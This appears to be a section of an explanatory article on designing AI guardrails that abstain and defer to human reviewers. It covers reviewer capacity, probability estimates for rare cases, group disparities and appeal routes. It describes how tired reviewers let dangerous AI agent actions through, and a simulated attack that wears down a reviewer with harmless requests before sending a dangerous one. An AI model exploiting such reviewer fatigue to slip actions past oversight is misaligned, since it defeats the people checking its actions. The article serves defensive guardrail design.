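### There are too few reviewers

Sending every doubtful case to a person can take a lot of work. At three minutes each, the 10,940 flags in the earlier example would take 547 hours, nearly 14 weeks of full-time work for one person. Reviewers would find 950 bad outputs, or one for about every 35 minutes of reviewing. If the company produced a million outputs a day, it would need 68 people working as reviewers eight hours a day.

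The company can account for a shortage of reviewers by raising *c*. If reviewers cannot keep up when an abstention costs 2, the company can calculate as if it cost 5. This narrows the range in which abstaining is best from 2–80% to 5–50%. Review then covers only the cases where it saves the most, because releasing and rejecting both have high expected costs.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adjusts this cost automatically. A language model answers questions, and the software either accepts each answer or sends it to an expert. The cost of sending it includes the extra time other questions will spend waiting. Suppose experts finish one review per round, each waiting question costs 1 per round, and no more questions arrive. Adding a question to an empty queue then costs 1, while adding one to a queue of ten costs 11. As the queue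 grows, an answer must be more likely to be wrong before the software sends it to an expert.

In tests with medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts could finish each review before the next question arrived, but it was essential for keeping costs low when they were slower. The method assumes that experts are always right. It also must accept the model's answer when the queue is full, whereas a guardrail could then reject the most dangerous outputs.

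Sending reviewers too many actions can let more dangerous ones through, because reviewers tire. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on an AI agent's first 25 actions, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further action until it reaches 20%. When the system sent the reviewer all 125 actions in the test set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64%, 42% did. For a reviewer who could handle 50 actions before tiring, 39% got through with full review and 22% at the best setting, which sent 72% of actions.

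These results follow from the fatigue that Turan assumed, and no human reviewers took part, so the percentages are weak evidence about real workplaces. But the results show that the reviewers' error rate *m* can depend on how often a guardrail abstains. A company that measures *m* in a trial with few abstentions could seriously underestimate it.

### Nobody knows *p* for a rare case

The cost rule needs a probability, and a company has the least data on rare legitimate cases. The abstract of *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. A hand-coded rule may have no probability estimate at all.

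*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) points out that the decision requires knowing only which side of each threshold the probability is on, not its exact value. In the first example, a company needs to know only whether *p* is below 2%, above 80% or in between.

Suppose reviewers examine five randomly chosen flagged build files and find that all five are legitimate. If *p* were 45% or more for build files, this would happen at most about 5% of the time. The five cases are therefore reasonable evidence that *p* is below 80% and that the guardrail should stop rejecting build files outright. To show with the same confidence that *p* is below 2%, so that the guardrail could simply release them, the reviewers would need about 149 legitimate files in a row. When reviewers have only a few cases, abstaining is often the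 only choice the evidence supports.

A company gets this evidence only if someone examines the flagged outputs. Saketos and colleagues describe a similar problem with software that can check an answer only by sending it to an expert. If the first few reviews happen to go well, the software may overestimate how accurate the answers are and stop requesting the reviews that would correct the estimate. Their method avoids this by using the lowest accuracy consistent with the reviews so far. A guardrail that rejects everything it flags can err in the opposite direction, because no one learns which rejections were wrong. Sending a small random sample of them to reviewers would provide the missing data.

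The guardrail could abstain when nobody has reviewed that kind of output before. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls this "novelty" and distinguishes it from ambiguity, where a model has enough examples but still cannot determine which answer is right. More data may not resolve ambiguity if it leaves out the relevant fact, as with two identical commands sent for different reasons. A separate program can detect novelty by comparing each new case with past ones, so a company could add one without rewriting its existing rule.

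Unfamiliar cases may not be legitimate. Hendrickx and colleagues list broken sensors, gradual changes in the data, and inputs designed to mislead a model among the causes of novelty. Novelty is therefore a reason to doubt the rule's decision, but the case still needs a check.

### Abstaining can widen gaps between groups

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied models that abstain whenever their confidence is below a threshold. It tested them on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, each divided into groups. On all five, average accuracy on the cases they still answered rose as the models abstained more, but the groups with the lowest accuracy benefited much less.

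In one task, models judged how two sentences were logically related. When a model abstained on half of the pairs, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20. In another task, identifying hair colour in photographs, abstaining lowered accuracy in the worst group. Within that group, the model was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident, so abstaining on low-confidence cases removed a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones.

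In the X-ray task, for example, a model can learn to detect chest tubes instead of fluid around the lung, because doctors often treat the fluid with a tube. It may then confidently miss the fluid in patients without a tube, including those who haven't been treated yet. An abstention threshold does not help these patients, because the model's confidence is above it.

A hand-coded rule can produce the same pattern if its operator uses one value of *p* for all its flags. Suppose a rule flags 1,000 outputs and is right about 950 of them. *p* is then 95%, and with the costs in the first example, the guardrail should reject. But if 40 of the flagged outputs are build files and only two of those are bad, *p* for build files is 5%. Rejecting all 40 costs 380, releasing them costs 200 and abstaining costs 80. An operator who uses the overall 95% would reject the build files, even though abstaining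 on them costs the least.

Jones and colleagues found a partial remedy, which was to train models to reach similar accuracy in every group before allowing them to abstain. Abstaining then improved accuracy in all the groups, but the training required knowing which group each example belonged to. The equivalent for a hand-coded rule is to estimate *p* separately for each kind of output, which an operator can do only for kinds that someone has thought to record.

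### People can abuse an exception route

Any route that lets a technician through may also attract attackers. In Turan's simulation, an attacker tired the reviewer with harmless requests before sending a dangerous one. Referring fewer routine requests to the reviewer delayed the attack's success but did not prevent it.

The cost rule can account for abuse, because abuse raises *p* among the people who use the appeal route. Suppose half of the people who appeal a block are attackers, and reviewers wrongly release 10% of attackers' requests. With *M* at 100, an appeal costs 7 on average and a final rejection 5, so the company should close the route or make it harder to misuse. If only one in five is an attacker, an appeal costs 4 and a final rejection 8, so the route is worth keeping.

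Requiring better evidence can lower *p* again without closing the appeal route to everyone. An attacker can easily invent a reason but will find it harder to create a repair order in a hospital's own records. A company could require such a record for appeals about dangerous actions and accept a simple explanation for a blocked build file, where a wrong decision would do much less harm.
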